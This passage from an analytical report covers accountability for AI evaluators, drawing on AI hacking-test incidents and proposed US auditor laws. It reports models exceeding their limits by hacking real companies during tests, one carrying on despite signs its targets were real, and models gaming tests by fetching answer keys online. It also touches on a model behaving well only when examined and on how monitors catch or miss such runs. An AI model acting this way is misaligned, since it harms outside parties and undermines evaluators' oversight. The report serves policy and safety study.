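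### Eleven months without biological-weapons filters

In May 2025 Anthropic began using filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. Until April 2026, these filters did not work on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off the blocking and logging.

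Logging was off, so Anthropic would have seen no warnings whatever users asked for. The absence of warnings could still have been a clue, because some people on these platforms had the job of asking for dangerous material and a working filter should have recorded many attempts. Anyone comparing the figures for each platform might have found zero hard to believe.

Anthropic could also have tested the filter on each platform by sending a forbidden request through it. It is unclear how many developers did this routinely, and The Next Web noted that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. But the gap began with a more basic omission in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which did not examine the contractor platforms as a source of risk. METR reviewed only the part of the report about automated research, so this omission was outside the scope of its review.

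Anthropic later had a model search every message people sent on the platforms in those months. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to provoke the model. Staff read the 62, along with 30 of the deliberate attempts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

The gap was just as serious whatever the contractors did with it, but outcome bias would lead people to excuse this failure because apparently nothing came of it. Anthropic seems to have accepted that the outcome didn't make the gap less serious, because it raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". It also concluded that it was now more likely to have similar problems it didn't know about.

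### How the companies divided the blame

Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is a good attitude for making repairs, but it does not settle who was at fault, and Anthropic also listed precautions that both companies could have taken. OpenAI and Meta attributed the open connection to a misconfiguration in the testing environment. Irregular accepted that it had missed the clash of names and that internet access had been available unintentionally. Its co-founder Omer Nevo conceded that the company still had a lot to improve (Calcalist, *We still have a lot to improve*). But it also blamed a particular set-up in its customers' software, according to Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026).

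Irregular may not have meant the machines to be offline. A source told Axios that the machines had internet access for realism, and that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*). Anthropic used both "misconfiguration" and "misunderstanding" to describe what happened. If Irregular intended the machines to be offline, it set them up wrongly. If it intended them to be online and had told Anthropic, then Anthropic put a false statement in its prompt. If neither company asked the other, they share the blame.

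The contracts might show who had to confirm that the machines were offline, who had to watch the logs, and who would compensate the companies that the models attacked, but they are not public. Outsiders also do not know who set the deadlines. Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation. That might explain why nobody read thousands of long records, but it hardly explains why nobody checked whether the machines were online.

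Some of the blame belongs to the way Anthropic trained its models, as well as to the test environment that Irregular built. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because Claude had kept stating that it was in a simulation. It later withdrew this, writing that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model generally carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic had seen milder forms of this recklessness in earlier models, but its checks before release had not revealed anything so severe.

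Irregular was also blamed for the Hugging Face attack, which happened in OpenAI's own environment and did not involve Irregular. Frenkel described the attack as one of Irregular's tests in *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*, a profile for *The New York Times*.

### Safer tests, and what they may miss

Irregular cut off internet access for every model it tests until it has a new way of containing them. Anthropic paused external hacking tests of unreleased models, then resumed them on the new terms it set out in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Testers should keep models offline by default and confirm this before every evaluation. They should also check that the task can be solved, since a model with an impossible task is more likely to look for a way round it. A monitor must watch each run and end it if the model goes out of bounds. AISI now requires a positive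 reason for granting internet access and is adding live monitoring.

These changes would probably have prevented most of the harm. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in its incidents. A different monitor, which examines a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it also treated the model's claim to be in a simulation as true.

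Offline tests are less realistic because real attackers use the internet, as Irregular pointed out. A model that is harmless offline might be dangerous with a search engine, so an offline test could lead to a false approval. But internet access can also make a test less informative. OpenAI's models went to Hugging Face looking for answers, and ComplexDiscovery describes how Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, fetched the answer key to a test from a public website instead of solving the task. Most of Anthropic's hacking evaluations were already meant to be offline, so the company is giving up less realism than it might seem.

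Letting models reach only a few approved services is a compromise that can fail. OpenAI allowed access to a software service, which became the way out, and Kimi K3 got its answers through a list of approved sites. Most tests should probably stay offline, and the few that need a connection should have a monitor that can stop them.

Anthropic also wants testers to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as descriptions of the test. This is safer, but testers then learn less about whether a model respects unstated limits, which matters because ordinary users often don't spell theirs out.

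### Wider searches and METR's role

In August, while gathering files for METR's review, Anthropic's staff discovered that the company's first search had missed a set of records. Those records contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious.

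METR's agreement with Anthropic initially runs for eight weeks, while Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI. The agreement also lets employees share confidential information with the investigators. AISI said it also intended to have METR review its incident. METR has documented 44 cases of AI agents defying their users' intentions, breaking out of tests or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It wants outsiders to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, and to be able to run the models and study their training data.

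### Was disclosure rewarded?

One company's disclosure helped other reviewers find a fault at another company that had gone unnoticed since January. OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic's search, Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI about its separate incident on 29 July.

It is less clear whether disclosure helped the companies that came forward. They faced weeks of alarming headlines and calls for new laws, and some commentators suspected a stunt to show off how powerful the models were, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Google learned of its incidents at the end of July and felt that they did not require public disclosure. Google went public about seven weeks after Anthropic. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin,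 2026) drew attention to the delay, but Google had avoided the worst of the August coverage.

The quality of a disclosure seems to have made little commercial difference. AISI stated how many incidents there were, when it detected them and which models were involved. The Record contrasted this with Irregular's post, which gave no total and no dates for its promised improvements. Critics called the post "spin" and "full of excuses". Yet by late September Irregular was raising money at a valuation of $1.5 billion, up from a reported $450 million a year earlier, and Nevo said the bad publicity had done no damage.

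OpenAI and Anthropic kept working with Irregular. They may have judged it fairly, since they had seen far more of its work than the public had, and a tester can still be useful after one bad mistake. They may also have had few alternatives. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026) names only Irregular, METR and Apollo Research as among the few organisations able to run advanced hacking tests.

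Anthropic found its incidents only because it searched for them. A developer that has never searched its old test records can claim it has had no incidents, and people who judge by outcomes will think it was more careful than Anthropic. Protected reporting like aviation's might make developers less afraid to disclose the incidents they find, but it would not make them search their records.

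## Proposed rules for AI auditors in 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, while AI companies were disclosing their testing failures, politicians in Washington and California were drawing up rules for auditors of AI developers. Most of these rules cover who may be an auditor and what auditors must report. Only one, a federal bill, directly addresses what happens to an auditor who approves a model that then causes a disaster. The bill would protect the auditor from nearly all lawsuits but would allow its licence to be revoked even if the auditor had done nothing wrong.

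### Which rules are in force

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Must developers use an outside reviewer? |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed in September | Six companies promised to hire one by 31 December |
| FRONTIER Act | A bill in the House of Representatives | Yes, for the biggest developers |
| California's SB 813 | Law, takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No |
| California's AB 1405 | Law, registration begins in 2029 | No, but some auditors must register |
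| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The Act is law and the code is voluntary | Under the code, usually |

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the White House accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX later agreed to dates and promised to have minimum standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors are due to be hired. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Because the pledge is voluntary, what an injured person may sue an auditor for still depends on ordinary law and the auditor's contract.

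Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with co-sponsors from both parties, and it went to two House committees (LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026)). OpenAI supports it, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the AI bills that cleared a committee that summer had reached the House floor by 17 September. The FRONTIER Act will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January.

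The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, but not to hire outside evaluators. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that don't evaluate their models. Developers that sign the code of practice agree to use qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched early and found nobody suitable. Under the code, evaluators should have expertise in the relevant risk, good information security, and no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. The code does not create a licence that evaluators could lose, and it leaves their liability to national law.

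### What the American texts require of auditors

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years to have a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety plans. Those that have spent $10 billion and have revenue above $5 billion would also need a federally licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether the plans are good enough and report at least every six months.

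SB 813 sets up a voluntary scheme in which California recognises expert auditors. Its final text gives the state until January 2028 to write the criteria. AB 1405 covers audits of whether a developer has the controls that state law requires. Many of the tests that METR and similar groups run would probably fall outside it. The table compares the federal licence with the two California laws, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) give in full.

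| | FRONTIER Act, licensed verifiers | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifications | A federal official approves their methods and staff | Expertise in AI risk, and enough technical staff | The team must have the skills the audit needs |
| Independence | From the AI industry, with details left to regulations | No operational or management dependence on the client | No interest likely to impair objectivity, and no auditing their own work |
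| Payment | No rule in the bill | Market rates, never tied to the result | Reasonable fees, with no explicit ban on tying them to the result |
| Liability | Near-total immunity for catastrophic harm | No rule on suits against auditors | No rule |
| Records | 5 years | Adequate documentation, and 5 years for anything redacted | 10 years |
| Loss of status | Mandatory if a verified model proves inadequately protected, with one exception | For poor work, false statements, conflicts or security lapses | For breaking the rules, after notice and a chance to respond |

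The FRONTIER Act forbids paying its yearly compliance auditors according to their findings, but it doesn't extend the ban to licensed verifiers, whose judgement matters more. The regulations could do so.

Two of the disclosure rules would help an auditor who later faces blame. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers must describe any serious limits on their access. Under AB 1405, auditors must list anything within their scope that they did not assess, along with gaps in the evidence. These disclosures help show what an auditor could have found out, which an investigator needs to know to apply the foresight standard.

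In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, accounting commentator Jim Germer (2026) argued that oversight under the FRONTIER Act would begin too late without truly independent verification and records made as events happen. The bill requires verifiers to keep the material behind each report, but that material would show little about why a manager dismissed a warning months before the verifier arrived.

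### Losing a licence without doing anything wrong

Under the harshest provision in the FRONTIER Act, the government must revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier has approved "fail to achieve or have failed to achieve" acceptable protection against catastrophe. The verifier can keep its licence only by showing that it identified the fault and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the failure happened because the developer did not carry it out.

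That exception would not help a careful verifier that missed a fault no known test could detect. For example, if a model had learned to behave well whenever it was examined, the verifier would have had nothing to report but could still lose its licence. Under SB 813, California must instead consider an auditor's standards, honesty, independence and record-keeping before suspending it, and harm is not on the list. This is process accountability, which means answering for how a judgement was reached, whereas the federal rule is close to outcome accountability.

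The bill would not automatically count a catastrophe against the verifier. It defines acceptable protection as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking probability into account. A model with a 1-in-100,000 chance of disaster might meet that test and still cause one. But an official would have to estimate the probability after the disaster, and in the experiments on blame, people who knew about a harm overestimated how likely it had been.

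A strict rule can also be reasonably defended. A licence exists to protect the public, so the government might withdraw it from an honest verifier whose methods no longer work, much as an airline might ground a blameless pilot whose eyesight has failed. This argument supports suspending the licence while experts examine the methods. It is a weaker argument for mandatory revocation, particularly if the other licensed verifiers use the same methods and would have missed the same fault.

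The rule would also encourage defensive caution. A verifier could protect itself by listing every conceivable weakness with a recommended fix, in the hope that the list would include the cause of the next failure. Developers would struggle to find the serious problems in a list of 300. The bill limits this tactic a little, because the recommended fix must have been adequate.

### Immunity from lawsuits

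The FRONTIER Act would strongly protect verifiers from lawsuits. Anyone licensed at the time of the assessment would be immune from claims over a catastrophe involving the model, except for "willful misconduct" that causes death or serious physical injury. The bill takes its definition of that term from a law protecting the makers of emergency vaccines, under which a person must have acted to achieve a wrongful purpose and knowingly ignored a great and obvious risk. The victim would need clear and convincing evidence, and could not demand documents from the verifier until a judge had considered any motion to dismiss.

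A similar rule would have given the inspectors of the Brumadinho dam much more protection. The families would have had to prove far more than that the inspectors had lowered the pass mark without good reason. Their case would also have had to survive a motion to dismiss without the internal emails, which in the real case came from seized records.

The immunity has some odd limits:

- It applies to catastrophes, which the bill defines as killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. A verifier whose mistake contributed to eight deaths could apparently be sued for ordinary negligence, while one whose mistake contributed to 80 could not.
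- Nobody could sue over purely financial damage from a catastrophe, even if the verifier had acted wilfully.
- It does not cover the yearly compliance auditors.

The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) explains the licensing scheme and the fines for developers but leaves out the immunity. The bill also forbids verifiers from knowingly making misrepresentations but sets no fine for it, although those who break the rule would lose their licence.

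### Choosing a liability rule

Supporters of immunity usually argue that nobody would review AI systems without it. Legislators could instead choose ordinary negligence, under which reviewers pay only if their work was careless. Strict liability would make them pay whenever harm follows an approval. A cap would limit how much they pay, and good-faith immunity would leave only dishonest reviewers liable.

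To see how these rules affect care and price, suppose that a $1 billion disaster follows 1 in 1,000 careful approvals and 3 in 1,000 careless ones, and that a careful review costs the reviewer $500,000 more than a careless one.

| Rule | Expected damages, careful | Expected damages, careless | Saved by being careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $1 million | $3 million | $2 million |
| Negligence, if courts make no mistakes | $0 | $3 million | $3 million |
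| Negligence, if courts wrongly blame half of careful reviewers | $500,000 | $3 million | $2.5 million |
| Negligence with a $10 million cap | $0 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Immunity for good faith | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Care is worth its cost to society here, because spending $500,000 on it prevents an average of $2 million in harm. It is also worth its cost to the reviewer under the first three rules, but not under the last two. In this example, hindsight bias adds $500,000 to the price of each careful review but doesn't make reviewers careless. Some reviewers will leave the business if clients won't pay the extra. Strict liability adds $1 million to the price.

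The table's figures hold only if reviewers can pay, and a company with 50 employees doesn't have $1 billion. If it could lose at most $10 million before going bankrupt, even strict liability would give it a financial incentive of only about $20,000 to be careful. Immunity would therefore change little for small specialist firms in the largest disasters. It would matter more for big accounting and consulting firms, which have a lot to lose and could supply many auditors.

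Compulsory insurance is one way to make liability meaningful for small reviewers, if insurers charge careful ones less. But insurers would struggle to set premiums because nobody has data on how often AI audits miss catastrophes. A moderate cap on damages with compulsory insurance would at least give victims some compensation and give insurers a reason to inspect auditors' work. Whatever the rule on damages, fear of losing a licence or reputation may do more than lawsuits to keep reviewers careful.

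### Could approval protect the developer?

The federal immunity protects verifiers, so victims could still sue the developer. California considered much broader protection. The March 2025 version of SB 813 gave civil immunity for harm from an AI system if a state-approved private body had certified it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) includes an early version with a softer rule. Courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

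Supporters of a shield can make a good case. Developers have little reason to volunteer for a tough audit if it won't help them in court. An audit also records what an outsider thought before the harm, so giving it weight counteracts hindsight.

But a liability shield would give developers a strong reason to seek a lenient auditor. Vale replaced an inspector that would not declare its dam stable with one that would, and a developer facing billions of dollars in claims would have even more reason to do the same. A complete shield would also treat a certificate as stronger evidence than it is, because a popular system could pass 10,000 tests without a failure and still fail hundreds of times a day. If both developer and verifier were immune, people hurt by a badly checked model could have nobody to sue.

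Supporters could reply that a shield should apply only if the state assigns the auditor and the developer hides nothing. Those conditions would remove much of the danger, but the early bill didn't include them. The final law makes an audit under the state's standards "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. This seems about right because a court can give credit for a thorough audit and ignore a superficial one, although jurors will still know about the harm when they judge how thorough the audit was.

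### How courts already guard against hindsight

In *A Positive Psychological Theory of Judging in Hindsight* (1998), Jeffrey Rachlinski argued that hindsight can turn negligence into something close to strict liability, because jurors who find a harm obvious afterwards will find almost any precaution inadequate. He thought courts had partly adapted, and that their best methods relied on standards fixed before the harm instead of asking jurors to forget it.

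In most American states, a jury in a medical malpractice case judges the doctor by the professional standard of care, which is what other competent doctors customarily do. That custom existed before the patient was hurt, so the outcome can't change it, although knowing the outcome can still change how an expert describes it. AI reviewers can't rely on this protection against outcome bias yet because their field has few settled customs. Under AB 1405, auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", and often none are available.

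Custom can also protect a whole profession that is too lax. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, tugboats without working radios missed storm warnings and lost their barges. The owners argued that most tugs did not carry radios. The judge, Learned Hand, replied that an entire trade might have been slow to adopt a sensible precaution. One could give the same reply to AISI's defence that open internet access was common practice in hacking tests.

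The *business judgment rule* gives company directors stronger protection. Courts will not second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith, with adequate information and without a conflict of interest, however badly it turned out. Rachlinski linked the rule to hindsight. Business decisions are too varied to have customs like those of medicine, so courts have no standard set in advance to judge them by and mostly decline to judge them.

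The rule still allows courts to punish poor preparation. In 1985 Delaware's Supreme Court held Trans Union's directors liable for approving the company's sale after a two-hour meeting, without properly informing themselves about its value. A version for AI reviewers could protect a decision only if the reviewer had no conflict of interest, read the evidence and recorded reasons. That would be better than the FRONTIER Act's immunity, which could protect an incompetent verifier unless someone proved wilful misconduct.

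The analogy with company directors has a weakness. Shareholders choose to accept business risks and can spread their money across many companies, so they may benefit when courts let directors take risks. People harmed by an AI model may never have agreed to use it, which is a reason to give its reviewers less freedom than directors have.

A third device is Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which bars a victim from using improvements made after an injury to prove that the defendant was negligent. The official notes to the rule quote a nineteenth-century English judge who rejected the idea that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older, therefore it was foolish before". Without the rule, companies might also delay repairs for fear of seeming to admit fault.

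The rule has gaps that matter for AI reviewers:

- It covers only measures taken after the injury. OpenAI's promises after the Tumbler Ridge shooting would qualify, but the looser referral criteria it had adopted before the shooting would not.
- Courts often treat an internal investigation as separate from the repair it leads to, so a candid report on what went wrong may still be used in evidence.
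- Federal appeals courts have generally limited the rule to the defendant's own repairs. If a developer adds a new test after a failure, someone suing the outside reviewer may be able to tell the jury about it.

Lawyers can also mention repairs for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible when the defendant denies it. The rule binds only courts, so a newspaper or licensing official can still treat every repair as an admission of fault.

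### Assurance levels and safe harbours

It is easier to judge a reviewer fairly if everyone knows how much assurance the reviewer promised. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, sets out the four AI Assurance Levels that AVERI promotes. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous checking designed to work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. A critic could then compare a failed first-level audit with what other first-level audits find, instead of with an ideal investigation.

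On accountability, they wanted high standards to stop audits becoming a box-ticking exercise, and safeguards for auditors' independence. They also wanted the number of auditors to grow quickly without a loss of quality. These aims conflict in the short run, because each demanding requirement excludes some potential auditors.

Independent researchers also risk being sued or losing their accounts, because many developers' terms of use forbid the kinds of attack that red-teamers carry out. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a *safe harbour* in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Developers would promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts, provided the researchers act in good faith and disclose their findings responsibly. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the idea.

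Developers that sign Europe's code of practice agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators over their testing or the findings they publish. The evaluators must meet conditions, such as not misusing confidential data and giving the developer a limited time to respond before publication.

A safe harbour protects people from punishment for finding a fault. It does not directly protect a reviewer accused of missing one, but it could help indirectly. If many outsiders had tested the same model under its protection and also found nothing, that would be good evidence that a competent reviewer could have missed the fault.

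### Who is independent, and who will do the work?

The leading evaluators have faced political attacks. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider them too close to the top AI companies. Critics have also pointed to links between some evaluators, including people at METR, and effective altruism, a movement that has long warned about AI catastrophe. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR's spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended, and METR says it takes no funding from frontier AI companies.

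These criticisms combine several different worries. A family connection to a company's board is a recognised conflict of interest, and the public should know about it even if it did not affect the findings. Membership of a movement is a much weaker objection, because many auditors have opinions about the risks they assess. Membership would also bias auditors towards false alarms, whereas closeness to the companies would bias them towards false approvals. The best test in either case is whether other reviewers reach the same conclusions from the same evidence.

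People also move between developers and evaluators. Curi reported that an Anthropic employee had recently left for METR. AB 1405 sensibly bars people for 12 months from auditing work in which they had a major role at their old employer, but lets them audit other work. A complete ban would exclude many of the people who understand these systems best.

Evaluators' dependence on access may be a bigger problem than personal ties. In Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind AB 1405, said evaluators had told her they are cautious because they hope the companies will give them access again. She wondered what they were avoiding saying. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers could face fines of up to $1 million a day for refusing a verifier reasonable access. But they would still choose and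 pay the verifier, which could still soften its report in the hope of keeping the client.

There is little evidence on who is willing to do this work. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September supporting standards for independent evaluators, which suggests interest but doesn't show how many would accept personal risk. Curi noted that large contractors such as Booz Allen already evaluate AI systems for clients. AB 1405 makes entry easier for licensed accountants by letting them follow their own profession's rules on independence and reporting. Accountants are used to signing opinions, though many would need technical help. In 2025 industry groups objected that AI auditing was still immature and costly, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

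Nobody seems to have measured how many qualified reviewers would refuse the work because of legal risk. Brazilian dam inspectors declined to sign many declarations after two engineers were arrested. But they were responding to a threat of prison, so their case is weak evidence of how reviewers would respond to a lawsuit with capped damages or the loss of a licence. The FRONTIER Act would require a yearly government study of how many verifiers exist, whether they can meet demand and what keeps others out. Congress would receive the first study after it had granted the immunity.

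## How the cases compare, and a procedure for assessing a reviewer

The people who received the heaviest punishments after these failures had not always done the worst work:

| Case | What someone signed or decided | What they could have known | Who judged them | Sanction | Caution, candour and recruitment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | Arthur Andersen approved the accounts | Probably much of the hidden debt | Congress, courts and clients | The firm collapsed | More warnings before bankruptcies, but no count of false alarms |
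| Baby P | Haringey left a child on its protection register at home | That he was at risk, though what the director knew is unclear | A minister, inspectors and the press | Unlawful dismissal of the director | Care applications up 62% by 2011–12, lower morale |
| Bawa-Garba | She treated a child with septic shock for gastroenteritis | The pneumonia, from an X-ray she saw three hours late | A jury, a tribunal and appeal courts | Suspended prison sentence and a suspension from practice | Half the GPs in one survey changed or stopped their reflections |
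| L'Aquila experts | They called a large earthquake improbable | That the risk was small but higher than usual, and that buildings were weak | Trial and appeal courts | Six-year sentences, later overturned | Resignations, and perhaps one defensive alert |
| L'Aquila official | He told the public there was no danger | That his argument about energy was wrong | The same courts | Two years, suspended | As above |
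| Brumadinho | Inspectors declared a dam stable at 1.09 | That engineers usually wanted 1.3 | Prosecutors, with court cases continuing | Arrests and charges, no convictions | Over 50 dams without a valid declaration two months later |
| 737 MAX | FAA evaluators left MCAS out of a training report | Little, unless they had asked more questions | Congress, and a jury that tried Boeing's pilot | The pilot was acquitted | No good data |
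| GPT-4o | OpenAI launched an update that felt off to testers | That it flattered users, if anyone had tested for it | OpenAI and journalists | None made public | A promise to give testers' doubts more weight |
| Tumbler Ridge | OpenAI banned a user without telling the police | In dispute | Courts, at an early stage | 41 lawsuits | Over 200 police referrals in a quarter, with no earlier figure |
| AI hacking tests | Testers ran models on machines that were online | That the machines were online | Clients and the press | None, and Irregular kept major clients | Stricter tests, and one disclosure that led to others |

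The amount of harm predicts the sanctions better than the quality of the work. The L'Aquila experts received prison sentences over a fairly sound estimate. Irregular missed something far easier to check, but nobody died, and it kept its major clients. At Brumadinho, the work was very poor and the harm very severe, yet no court has convicted anyone in almost eight years.

Higher courts undid some of the worst treatment, clearing the L'Aquila experts and ruling for Sharon Shoesmith. Each correction took at least two years, and by then others in their professions had seen the original punishment.

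Caution rose after most of the failures for which there are counts, but there is less evidence than one might expect that the added caution was defensive. Most of the extra care applications, and probably many of the refusals to declare dams stable, look more like overdue corrections.

The effects on candour are harder to see because a vague record looks much like an honest record of an uneventful day. The best evidence that protection helps comes from Danish air traffic control. Hardly anyone has measured the effects on recruitment, and vacancy figures and anecdotes can't show how many capable people considered a job and decided against it.

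These cases are also a biased sample, because nearly all of them became famous because of a false approval. They leave out careless reviews that ended well and most of the good products that reviewers blocked.

American intelligence analysts have faced public anger over both kinds of error. Critics blamed them for missing the plot behind the attacks of 11 September 2001, and then for reporting Iraqi weapons that did not exist. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, called this alternating blame "accountability ping-pong" and argued that it encourages symbolic reforms.

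The companion chapter *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers) explains why blaming analysts for missed threats tends to lead to false alarms, and the reverse. Blame can make an analyst quicker or slower to raise an alarm, as it can with social workers, but it doesn't make the analyst any better at telling countries that are building nuclear weapons from those that are not. To reduce both errors, the analyst needs better information or better methods.

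### Answering for the process or the outcome

California's SB 813 relies on process accountability, while the FRONTIER Act comes close to outcome accountability, which means answering for how a judgement turned out. An organisation can also combine the two. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research in 1999 and found that accountability produces careful, self-critical thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. Before they form an opinion, people have to know that they will need to explain it. Their audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and reasoning. It also helps if they can't guess what the audience already believes.

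People who are held to account tend to move towards their audience's view if they can guess it, and to defend what they did if they have already committed themselves. Almost none of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions are met when a reviewer first has to explain a sign-off after a disaster, to people who have already decided that it was negligent. Tetlock told Beck (2017) that accountability "virtually always influences how people make decisions, but it's not always good". In *Over-Accountability*, the law professors Gersen and Stephenson (2023) survey ways that holding officials to account can make their decisions worse.

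Laboratory experiments have mostly favoured process accountability. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, reported that process accountability made people search for information more thoroughly, give better-calibrated probabilities and put less additional money into failing investments. One explanation is that people think more clearly when they expect a defensible procedure to protect them from blame.

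Patil and colleagues doubted that this would carry over to workplaces. Participants in the experiments usually didn't know what their evaluators considered a good procedure, so they had to consider the problem from several sides. Employees normally do know, so they can follow the approved steps. The experimenters also often treated the two groups differently, interviewing the process group about its reasoning while merely paying the outcome group for good results. Participants may have responded to being treated with respect rather than to the type of accountability.

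The results also depend on the task. De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, found that process accountability consistently improved judgement on fairly simple tasks, where people can weigh each clue separately, but not on complex tasks, where the meaning of one clue depends on the others. Hoffmann (2017) reported the result stated in the title, *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*. Other researchers closely repeated a well-known experiment on putting more money into a failing investment, then tried again with stronger pressure and more participants. Neither process nor outcome accountability made a difference.

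The most realistic experiment supported judging people by outcomes. It took place during the 2014–15 season of a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies. About 1,850 people could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. They all took the same training course, and the organisers then randomly assigned them to be held accountable for their accuracy, the quality of their reasoning, or both equally. The reasoning score combined measures of habits associated with accuracy in earlier seasons, such as updating forecasts often, with other forecasters' ratings of each person's written explanations.

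| What forecasters answered for | Error of the group's average forecast | Share of readings of their explanations that changed someone's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Reasoning | 0.33 | 10.6% |

The error is a Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened. Lower is better, and someone who always said 50% on yes-or-no questions would score 0.50 on the tournament's scale. Individuals in the accuracy and reasoning groups did about equally well on early questions, but the accuracy group did better on later ones. However, people who had to answer for their reasoning wrote more persuasive explanations. When an explanation from any group led readers to change their forecasts, 85% of the changes were improvements.

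This is good evidence that people can learn from outcomes even when luck plays a large part. But the accuracy group received a new score about three times a month, whereas an AI reviewer who signs off ten releases a year, each with a 2% chance of a serious incident, would wait five years on average for the first incident. Reviewers should therefore probably be held accountable for their process when the danger is a rare disaster, and for their accuracy when they make frequent predictions that can be checked soon afterwards.

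### Six steps, in order

After a serious failure, an investigator who is independent of both the developer and the reviewer should proceed as follows:

1. Preserve the dated record. Copy the test logs, drafts, messages and sign-off before interviewing anyone, because people remember their doubts differently once they know the outcome. Copy everything, including messages that make the reviewer look good.
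2. Establish the scope, access and time the reviewer had, who set them, and what limits the sign-off stated. Work out the detection limit, and find out which tests comparable reviewers were running at the time.
3. Run a blind re-review. Remove identifying details from the original file, mix it with files from similar releases that ended well, and ask several fresh reviewers whether they would have signed each one.
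4. Trace the warnings. Find out who had doubts, what they wrote, whom they told and what that person did. Count how often the same people raised similar doubts about releases that went fine.
5. Classify the conduct of everyone involved, including the managers who set the scope and made the release decision.
6. Only then choose a sanction, retraining or neither, after letting each person respond to the findings.

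The blind verdicts should be final before step 4, because the failure will come up often in the interviews. At step 5 the investigator can apply the substitution test using the blind reviewers' actual decisions, instead of imagining what a colleague would have done. The failure counts once, in the Bayes calculation, and usually matters less than the file.

| Conduct | Typical evidence | Response |
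|---|---|---|
| Sound judgement | Most blind reviewers would also have signed | No sanction, and a search for better tests |
| Honest error | The reviewer misread a result that most others noticed | Retraining or closer supervision |
| Knowing shortcut | The reviewer skipped tests and didn't say so | A warning or a temporary ban on signing |
| Recklessness or dishonesty | The reviewer altered results or ignored an obvious danger | Dismissal, loss of any licence, or referral to prosecutors |

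The response should be the same as if the conduct had come to light without any harm. If people might be in danger while the investigation continues, an employer can stop the reviewer from signing anything new, provided it doesn't present this as a finding of guilt.

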